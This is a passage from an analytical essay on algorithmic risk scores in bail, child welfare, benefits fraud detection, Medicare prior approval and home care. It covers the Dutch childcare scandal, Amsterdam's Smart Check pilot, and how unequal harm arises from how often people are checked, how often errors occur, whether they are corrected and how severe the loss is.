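Another way to help reviewers would be to show them, as they decide, how biased the AI is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole in invented cases. Participants first decided without help, then with AI recommendations alone and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right only half the time. On average, a participant's accuracy differed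 between Black and white candidates by 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations alone and 11.1 with the charts added. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly.

Chance could produce nearly all of this apparently large improvement. Participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with AI and 32 with the charts, and they were right about 60 percent of the time throughout. At that accuracy, someone with no bias would still do better on one group than the other by luck, by an average of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant problem from the unequal numbers. But their measure counts a gap in either direction as bias, so the measured bias shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The charts also made no significant difference to how often people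 agreed with the AI. The study therefore gives little reason to think that such charts make reviewers fairer, though a version with equal numbers of decisions might.

### Judges who override risk scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the early experiments on how people use risk scores in government decisions. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova cite Green and Chen's 2021 work in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* for the idea that a score can both inform people about risk and change the criteria they apply. Court records can show what happens in real decisions.

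Kentucky's judges often departed from the recommendation, introduced in 2011, to release people at low or moderate risk without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Release without money bail rose more, presumably because many of the people who benefited would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway. More than half of the initial effect had gone by early 2016, and Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

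Fogliato and colleagues report that a 2019 version of Albright's study found judges overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson's explanation was that "for white defendants, moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while for Black defendants it suggested danger. The 2024 version of Albright's study still found that the recommendation widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. It attributed this mainly to differences between judges, because those in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention race, which may only reflect a narrower focus.

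Differences between judges can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. For example, two counties might have the same number of low-risk defendants. In one, 80 percent of them are white and 20 percent are Black, and the judge grants lenient bail to 60 percent of each group. In the other, the proportions are reversed and the judge grants it to 30 percent of each group. Across both counties, 54 percent of white defendants get lenient bail, compared with 36 percent of Black defendants. An inspector who reviewed each judge's cases separately could find no sign of discrimination.

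Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommended release or detention. A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she is good at judging risk, so they compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the records of lenient judges helped them estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

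On average, the rate of misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Because the comparison holds the release rate constant, a judge who released the wrong people also kept others in jail who would have turned up for trial.

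Yet one judge in ten did better than the algorithm, in both accuracy and fairness. These judges overrode it about as often as the rest and used the facts it considered in much the same way. The difference seems to be how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

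This study is the strongest evidence that letting people override a system may not protect anyone. It covers one city and measures success by missed hearings and new arrests. Although a judge might have released someone out of mercy, the law there allowed judges to consider only risk. The results were also similar when the researchers looked at missed hearings and new crimes separately. Banning overrides would have improved the decisions of most of these judges and worsened those of the best. A court could not easily identify the best judges without measuring each judge's results, because they had similar politics and years of experience to the others, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

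### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal is 18 or more, a flag appears and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

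The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had returned zeros instead of the true figures, so workers had often seen the wrong score. Fogliato and colleagues recalculated the scores for 10,946 calls and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Of 2,849 calls that should have carried the flag, 1,958 reached workers without it.

Workers nevertheless investigated about 77 percent of these high-risk calls, whether or not the flag appeared. They investigated calls whose displayed score was too low more often than correctly scored calls with the same true score. These families were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Workers were still taking the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 77 percent of high-risk calls, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of other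 calls, down from 61 percent.

Reviewers may have done less well when the fault caused a call to be wrongly flagged. They investigated those calls more often, and the families were less likely to need help, but there were only 41 such calls. Rejecting a flag also took more effort, because it meant going to a supervisor.

The study shows that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but not that they recognised which scores were wrong. The fault did not affect calls at random, so calls scored too low may have been more serious in ways that even the correct score did not capture. Most errors were also small, and when a flag was missing, the worker usually still saw a fairly high score. Unlike the randomised trials of child-protection tools, the study also cannot show how the tool affected children.

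Fogliato and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, by picking the highest displayed scores until it reached the same overall rate of investigation:

| Share of calls investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
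| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The gap between calls with and without Black children was 9 percentage points both before the tool and when staff used it, but would have been 15 under the tool alone. For poorer neighbourhoods, the gap was 1 point with staff and tool together, compared with 11 for the tool alone. Workers took account of other information, which happened to narrow the gaps. They did not override scores more readily for one race, as some Kentucky judges apparently did. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since families may differ in how much they need an investigation and measures of fairness can conflict, but the staff did not add a new disparity to the tool's own.

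Workers could hear what the caller said, which the tool did not use, and could look up the records that the faulty queries had misread. In the European hiring experiment, by contrast, participants saw only facts that the generic model already had, so they could disagree with the model but had no evidence with which to correct it.

They also seem to have had time to look. Fogliato and colleagues think this may have mattered, though they could not test it. Judges often have very little time. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), pretrial hearings last two to five minutes.

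Extra information and time are not enough if people don't know what to do with them. The judges in Angelova's study also knew things that the algorithm didn't, and this led most of them to make worse decisions. Many of the Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they had practice judging which facts in a long record matter. But even experienced decision-makers can miss errors in one direction. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but passed lighter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was too low.

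The tool's design may also have helped. It showed workers a number and no reasons, so anyone who wanted to understand a family's situation had to open the records. An explanation listing the zeros might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check.

The study ended in December 2017, when the tool was less than a year and a half old. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, the county will need to train new staff to screen calls without a score.

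## Why the harm falls hardest on vulnerable people

Hotline staff in Allegheny County kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool alone would have made it. But that gap measures only how often the county investigates families. Two families may face the same number of investigations and fare very differently afterwards, if one can get a mistaken finding reversed and the other loses a job while trying. The critics' third claim, that the harm falls hardest on people who are already vulnerable, covers both being flagged and everything that follows.

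### Four components of unequal harm

A person's expected harm from wrong decisions is the product of four things:

expected harm = number of checks × chance that a check goes wrong × chance that the error stands × loss if it stands

Suppose 5 percent of a benefit agency's checks on honest claimants end in a wrongful suspension, whoever the claimant is. Over a few years the agency checks Ana four times, because her irregular wages keep producing mismatches. It checks her neighbour, who has one employer and some savings, once. The neighbour has an 80 percent chance of getting a mistake corrected, while Ana has a 40 percent chance because her employers are slow to answer letters. An uncorrected suspension causes the neighbour 1 unit of harm and Ana 3 units, because she falls behind on her rent.

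| | Neighbour | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a check goes wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the error stands | 20% | 60% |
| Loss if it stands | 1 | 3 |
| Expected harm | 0.01 | 0.36 |

Ana's expected harm is 36 times her neighbour's, but an auditor who compared their error rates would find no disparity. Arguments about unfair algorithms usually focus on biased error rates, but the error rate is only the second of the four components. If the program were also biased against people like Ana and made errors in 10 percent of their checks, her expected harm would double to 0.72.

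Different remedies also affect different components. Halving the error rate for everybody would halve the harm to both people, but Ana's would still be 36 times her neighbour's. If Ana had her neighbour's 80 percent chance of getting an error corrected, her expected harm would fall from 0.36 to 0.12 without any change to the program. A fairer model, such as the one Amsterdam tried to build, called Smart Check, mainly affects the second component.

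The formula leaves out the harm that errors still cause after they are corrected, the resources that checks require, and the timing of errors. If one employer's late reports get Ana suspended several times in a row, the third missed rent payment probably does more damage than the first.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. In 2013, after journalists revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.

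The tax administration used a model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the high-scoring ones. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators. Foreigners living lawfully in the country could also claim the benefit, so citizenship did not determine who was entitled to it. The regulator called this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

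Staff had little chance of noticing the problem, because the system did not show them why an application had scored highly. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes similar gaps in the tax administration's central database of fraud signals. Several divisions could add and update signals, each by its own standards, and a caseworker could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it.

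The administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Until 2019 the administration used data from the list to train and test the models, which Enbergs and colleagues identify as a runaway feedback loop.

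Such a loop can create a disparity between groups that make mistakes equally often. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, and 10 percent of each group have made a mistake. Officials check 400 parents in the first group and find 40 mistakes, but check only 100 in the second and find 10. If a model treats everyone unchecked as correct, the first group appears to make mistakes four times as often. The model will then send more parents from that group for checking, and the extra mistakes found will seem to confirm its predictions.

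The repayment rule turned a check into a disaster. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the administration often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose childcare cost €15,000, of which the benefit covered €13,500, and the mother paid only €1,200 of her €1,500 share. She could prove 98 percent of the costs. A proportional rule would require her to repay 2 percent of the benefit, or €270, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €13,500, fifty times as much. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

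Debt collection made matters worse, because parents labelled as fraudulent or grossly negligent could not get a payment plan suited to their income. Enbergs and colleagues describe one way people lost the right to such a plan by mistake. Staff ticked a box labelled "1x1" to mark cases that needed further assessment, including those where someone had unknowingly filed a faulty return. Employees at the national debt-collection centre had been misinformed and thought the tick meant proven fraud.

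By 2025 the government had accepted about 40,000 parents as victims. Single parents, people on low incomes and families with a migration background were over-represented among them. Many lost savings, homes or jobs. The authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care. However, Statistics Netherlands later compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made placement in care more likely.

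The model was only partly responsible for this harm. It helped to decide whose applications staff examined, and its use of nationality made scrutiny more likely for non-Dutch parents. But investigators also pursued whole groups without needing a score. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could stop payments to all the parents who used it. The repayment rule harmed parents even when the administration had its facts right. The mother in the example really had underpaid by €300, so even a perfectly accurate model would have led to a demand for €13,500.

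Law and policy therefore explain most of the severity of the harm, and the model explains part of the unequal exposure to it. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the ruinous demands more evenly. A proportional repayment rule would have made most of those demands small, though non-Dutch parents would still have faced more checks. The critics' third claim fits the scandal well, as long as "automated analysis" is not treated as the whole cause.

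In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice and blamed the courts and parliament as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for the database of fraud signals. The government promised to pay each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancel their public debts. In 2025, more than five years after the court reversed its position, many parents with larger losses were still waiting for a decision.

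### Exposure: the French benefit scores

France's national family-benefits fund, Cnaf, is a current example of unequal exposure, the first component. It analyses data on more than 32 million people every month and calculates over 13 million risk scores, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group that is suing the fund. According to a court application published in translation by Amnesty International (2024), another plaintiff, the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid. La Quadrature du Net lists low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits among the factors that raise the score.

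In January 2026 Cnaf introduced a new version of its model and published the code. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing by the plaintiffs, lists many of the model's weights as odds ratios, which multiply the odds of an overpayment. In the part of the model that covers months without pre-filled income data, an in-work benefit of more than €250 a month multiplies the odds by 2.7, and total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month multiply them by 1.5. An income of twice the minimum wage halves them. For a household that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of an overpayment, the two benefit factors together raise the chance to about 18 percent, while the higher income alone would reduce it to about 2.6 percent.

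The filing's list of factors that raise the score in this version does not include the adult disability benefit. Disability can still affect the score indirectly. The plaintiffs cite a 2025 internal Cnaf study in which families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were over-represented in the top 5 percent of scores. Single parents, especially women, and households in which the claimant or partner came from outside the European Union were also over-represented.

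A high score makes a check much more likely. In 2021, scores triggered 254,158 checks among 13.66 million households, or about 1.9 percent. Staff check almost all of the cases in the top 1 percent of scores, according to minutes of a November 2025 Cnaf ethics-committee meeting quoted in the filing. If that was also true in 2021, a household in the top 1 percent was around fifty times as likely as the average household to face a score-triggered check, and this group accounted for more than half of those checks.

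In defence of the system, Cnaf told the committee that it had excluded sensitive variables such as sex and nationality from the start, according to minutes published by Cnaf (2025). In passages quoted by the plaintiffs, it argues that the model uses facts Cnaf already needs to calculate entitlements, and that any other way of choosing cases, including a random draw, would also put more pressure on some groups than on others. It accepts that the score by design selects poorer households more than well-off ones, but says that the score selects households with no resources less often. It also disputes that its own study is reliable enough to prove indirect discrimination.

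The fund has good reason to check some households more than others. A household that receives no income-tested benefit cannot receive too much of one, and people whose wages change every month have more chances to make a mistake. Checking everyone at the same rate would waste many checks. But even a perfectly calibrated score puts more of the burden on honest people who resemble those who were overpaid. Suppose 20 percent of a group of 1,000 poor households have been overpaid, and the fund checks all 1,000. The fund is right to suspect this group more than others, but 800 households that did nothing wrong still have to produce their papers.

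Whether that burden is acceptable depends on what a check involves and what it finds. Cnaf could strengthen its case by publishing how often score-triggered checks uncover an overpayment, and the average amount, for single mothers, disabled people and everybody else. If checks on single mothers found errors much less often than other checks, the score would be selecting them too readily. The total amounts recovered don't show whether this is happening. Cnaf (2026) reports 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but score-triggered checks can only be a small part of those 29.2 million if they remain near their 2021 level.

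The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, is considering a request to annul the fund's September 2024 refusal to withdraw the scoring system, according to a brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers. Ten more organisations joined the original 15 plaintiffs in January 2026. The national ombudsman has sided with the plaintiffs on discrimination. One dispute is whether the score counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. Cnaf argues that inspectors do not see the scores, and the plaintiffs reply that inspectors receive the cases in order of score. Early in 2026 the plaintiffs expected a public hearing that spring and wanted the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

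### Correction: the denials nobody appeals

Most American insurers let patients appeal against a denial, so an error stands only if nobody appeals or the appeal fails. Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, reports that more than 75 percent of contested denials under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, are overturned, but that 82 percent of people do not pursue the matter after the first denial. He gives no source for these figures, but they are close to those insurers reported to the government for 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12 percent of that year's 3.2 million denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

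On Howie's figures, 1,000 denials lead to 180 appeals, of which about 135 succeed. The other 820 people never appeal. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the three-quarters success rate may not apply to those 820 denials. But if even one in six of them was wrong, more wrong denials would stand than appeals had corrected. A successful appeal does not always prove a mistake either, since the doctor may have supplied a missing document. The figures also cover all denials, including many in which AI played no part.

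A high success rate on appeal can thus be a bad sign, because it shows how much an ordinary patient loses by not appealing. An insurer might cite the same rate as proof that the safeguard works. People who are ill, confused or without a relative to help are plausibly the least likely to appeal. The patients in the nH Predict lawsuit, who had just left hospital, were in that position. The overall rates cannot confirm this pattern, because they do not show who appealed. An insurer could find out by comparing appeal rates by age, income and diagnosis, and by reviewing a random sample of uncontested denials.

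### Delay: prior approval under WISeR

An error can also do lasting harm before someone corrects it. In January 2026 the US government began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required approval before treatment. In these states it now requires approval for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Private contractors use AI to review the requests.

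KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) describes the safeguards. A contractor must get a second opinion from a human clinician before it acts on an AI recommendation to deny a request. The government audits the decisions and can cut a contractor's payment or end its contract for inappropriate denials. However, contractors also receive a share of the savings from denials, 10 to 20 percent according to the American Heart Association, as quoted by Howie.

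Requiring a clinician only for denials is sensible in one respect. Approving a request too readily does the patient little immediate harm, so human effort goes to the decisions where a mistake would hurt. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports a claim by Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health handles Oklahoma, that its system immediately approves 88 percent of the requests that the clinical data support. The other 12 percent get no immediate approval. About 207,500 people in the six states used these services in 2024. If each made one well-supported request a year and Oklahoma's rate held everywhere, about 25,000 of them would have to wait.

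*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement to Deny* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that answers to prior authorization requests took 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals in April. The government's limits are three days for a routine request and one day for an urgent one. A survey by Washington state's hospital association found that patients who used to have a procedure within about two weeks were now waiting four to eight weeks.

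These figures come from people with a stake in the outcome. Cantwell is a senator who wants to end the trial, and the survey covered 16 hospitals that have to do the extra paperwork. Her report also gives one and three days as the approval times before WISeR, which is odd for a programme that seldom required approval, and both match the government's limits exactly. But if the hospital's measurements are right, 15 to 20 days exceeds those limits, whatever the earlier approval times were.

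A wrongful denial can harm a patient even when it is later reversed. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with scoliosis, asked for a spinal injection in February. The contractor denied it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March after an appeal, more than seven weeks after the first application. His case would count as a success in statistics on appeals, but while he waited, the pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but his clinic would not accept the money during the appeal.

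The formula for expected harm therefore needs a fifth quantity, the loss from an error that someone later corrects. A check also burdens people when there is no error. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, lives two and a half hours from the clinic where he gets injections for his back. He drove there in February, learned that he needed approval, and went back about a month later for the injection. The two trips took ten hours of driving, while a patient who lived around the corner would have lost perhaps an hour. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone.

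Doctors doubt that the clinicians' review always catches mistakes. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but received a denial that cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection for a patient and learned that the patient did not qualify for one in the mid-back. Doctors suspect the AI made up these details. Friese told KFF Health News that he had heard of no such errors, and a tired human could also have made them. In either case, the reviewer, if there was one, missed a plain contradiction in the file.

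Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, replied to Howie that the trial, like any pilot, had "presented challenges that have tested existing provider workflows". It did not answer his further questions about how it was dealing with these problems or how much it had earned from denials. An executive at Zyter, the Arizona contractor, acknowledged in April a large backlog of payments to doctors going back to January, which the government said was being cleared. On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, agreed with Democratic lawmakers that the trial should have gone to Congress for review. By the end of May the lawmakers had introduced resolutions to repeal it, which had little chance of passing without Republican votes.

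Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, so the government has good reason to want some control. But according to KFF, while skin substitutes made up 83 percent of spending on the services in the WISeR trial, only 9 percent of the patients received them, and 86 percent received treatment for spine or joint pain. Most of the rise in spending came from higher prices, which prior approval does not reduce. A separate nationwide change to payment rates was expected to cut spending on skin substitutes by almost 90 percent in 2026. WISeR therefore mostly delays treatment for people in pain, whose care had not become much more expensive for Medicare.

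### Severity: home care in Arkansas

The same percentage cut can inconvenience one person and endanger another. In 2016 Arkansas changed how it set hours of home care for disabled and elderly people on low incomes. Until then, a nurse had visited each person and judged how many hours of help they needed. Afterwards, the nurse asked a long list of questions, and a program used the answers to assign the person to one of a fixed number of levels, each with its own allowance of hours.

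Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The computer program cut this to 32 hours, a 43 percent reduction, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who entered the answers could not change the result. The amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems was in the same care programme.

Cutting Dobbs's care from 56 hours a week to 32 reduced the average time with somebody in the house from eight hours a day to about four and a half. Someone who can dress and cook but likes company would be lonelier after losing the same 24 hours, but safe. A person who cannot move from bed to chair may spend those hours hungry or in soiled clothes. An audit that counted only hours would record the same loss in both cases.

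The state defended the formula as more consistent than its nurses, but lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas, who sued on behalf of clients, found that the software did not apply the formula correctly. It did not properly account for cerebral palsy and diabetes. Clients could hardly have discovered this without a lawsuit, because the letters announcing the cuts did not explain the calculation. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the system because the state had not followed the required procedure when it adopted it.

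Fixing the program's bugs would have left part of the harm in place. Officials chose how many hours went with each level, so a correctly coded program could still have given Dobbs too few. A nurse told to cut the same total number of hours could have taken them from the person who would be lonely without them, and left Dobbs with enough help to get through the day. The program could make that choice only if the questionnaire captured the difference between their needs.

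### The person nobody flags

A system can also harm vulnerable people by overlooking them. Rosa, a hypothetical 82-year-old, lives in a city that uses a program during heatwaves to choose which 1,000 of its 10,000 oldest residents to visit. The program gives higher scores for frequent medical appointments and certain prescriptions. Rosa has not seen a doctor for three years because she cannot manage the stairs from her flat. Her records make her look healthy, so she gets a low score and no visit.

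Rosa is a false negative, harmed by too little attention. The four components still fit her case if the city counts leaving someone off the list as a decision. The program makes this decision about her in every heatwave, and gets it wrong for the same reason each time. The error will almost certainly stand, because a person who receives no letter has nothing to appeal against. The loss might be her life. Rosa also fits the definition of vulnerability, because the stairs that put her in danger also keep her out of the data.

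Counting only wrongful flags would miss the harm to Rosa, because the program failed her by not flagging her. A fraud program probably wouldn't flag her either, since little in her records would arouse suspicion, but in that case being overlooked would be good for her. Reducing how often systems flag vulnerable people is therefore a good goal when a flag leads to an investigation, but a bad one when it leads to help.

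How much the program has harmed Rosa depends on what the city would have done without it. If the city would have drawn 1,000 names at random, she has lost a one-in-ten chance of a visit. If it would have visited nobody, she is no worse off. If a district nurse who knew the building would have called on her, she has lost a visit that was almost certain.

The French fund faces a version of this problem. It told its ethics committee that it targets overpayments because claimants or its own offices eventually correct 90 percent of underpayments but only 40 percent of overpayments. If the estimate is right, most uncorrected errors are probably in the claimants' favour. But the remaining 10 percent of underpayments leave families without money they are owed, and a model built to find overpayments does not search for underpayments.

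### The wealthy person wrongly flagged

Suppose a bank's program wrongly flags a company director's property purchase as money laundering and freezes her account. Her lawyer gets the account released in three days, but by then the sale has fallen through and she has lost a €50,000 deposit. In the same week, a benefit agency wrongly stops a €600 payment to a man who has €1,000 in the bank, and he never receives the money. The director's loss in money is more than eighty times as large as his.

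Economists often assume that equal percentage losses hurt equally, which means that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth. If the director has €5 million, she lost 1 percent of it, and her welfare fell by about 0.01. The man lost 60 percent of what he had, so his welfare fell by about 0.92, roughly ninety times as much. The exact ratio depends on the assumption, but an agency that ranks errors by their size in euros will investigate the director's case first whatever the ratio is.

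The bank still wronged the director, and for those three days she could not stop the loss. Like the surgeon who is in hospital when a deadline letter arrives, she was temporarily vulnerable despite her wealth. Her case does not refute the critics' third claim, which concerns how harm is distributed across everyone a system assesses. Her case would count against the claim if people like her often met such errors, could rarely get them corrected and were ruined by them. A bank could protect her by letting customers reach someone with the power to release an urgent payment the same day. A tenant with no lawyer, a frozen account and rent due that evening would need the same service.

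## Whether a fairer model removes the problem

An agency that made far fewer mistakes, and spread them evenly, would do much less damage. Some people who build automated systems accept that earlier ones did serious harm, and blame careless design. The Dutch tax administration used citizenship as a sign of risk, and Robodebt used an average that the law did not allow. These builders argue that a careful team would leave such factors out, test its model for bias, correct what it found and start with a small trial. But a better model mainly reduces the chance that a check goes wrong, which is only one of the four components of unequal harm, and it would not have softened the Dutch repayment rule.

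Few agencies have tested this, and Amsterdam is the best-documented exception. Rotterdam never ran code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French benefits fund said it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, also finds little evidence on how such systems behave in use.

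### Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually decide whom to investigate in place of the caseworker. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. They projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

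The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 data points. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, these covered the applicant's address and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If Smart Check flagged an application, one enforcement officer would check whether it deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and an official from another department would decide.

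The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to use fewer facts and leave out age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the plan. It wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

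The city defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. The model's first version failed this test in May 2022. Although it did not use nationality as an input, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

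To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more to Western applicants who had made them. For example, if 40 of 100 past investigations of non-Western applicants found errors and each of those 40 counts as half a case, the model learns from 20 errors in 80 cases, a rate of 25 percent instead of 40. After this change, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

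Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal rates for two broad groups could hide unequal rates within them. For instance, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, and if the team fixed that, it might still be unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods.

From April to July 2023 Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person reviewed the same applications. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction:

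| Who or what chose the cases | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First version, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted version, in testing | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted version, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Journalists who tested the model also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a disparity the city had not checked for. The register entry still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages, although it marks the system as out of use.

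In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

### A failed idea or a successful test

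De Zwart and the Participation Council saw the pilot as confirmation that the idea was wrong. The city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, and still produced a biased model that did not outperform city staff. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact residents in person.

The opposite reading is that the test worked. The city measured the model against its own caseworkers, published what it was doing, and stopped before the results could harm many people. By its own rough estimate, it had spent €535,000. The Australian officials behind Robodebt also ran pilots and learned that most people would not respond, but they went ahead anyway.

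The pilot was too small to show exactly how biased the model was. Reliably detecting a difference between wrong-flag rates of 12 and 9 percent takes about 1,600 people in each group, and the pilot had fewer than that in total. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, but with so few cases it could hardly have said that of any model. Another year of data might have cleared Smart Check or strengthened the case against it.

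Still, the result is evidence against the view that careful design is enough. The reweighted model passed its bias test and then failed with live applicants, so a clean test on old data is not enough to show that an agency's system is fair. The result is a good argument for live trials, since this one exposed a failure that the earlier test had missed. We can conclude little from it about the caseworkers, whom the city went back to using, knowing that its own analysis had found them biased too.

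### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam could also have chosen a different definition of fairness, and a model that satisfies one definition may have to violate another. For example, in two groups of 1,000 claimants, 20 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second might have misstated their income. A model treats the groups alike by two measures if it catches half of the misstatements in each group and half of its flags in each group are correct.

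| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated claims | 200 | 100 |
| Misstated claims flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Honest claimants | 800 | 900 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 12.5% | 5.6% |

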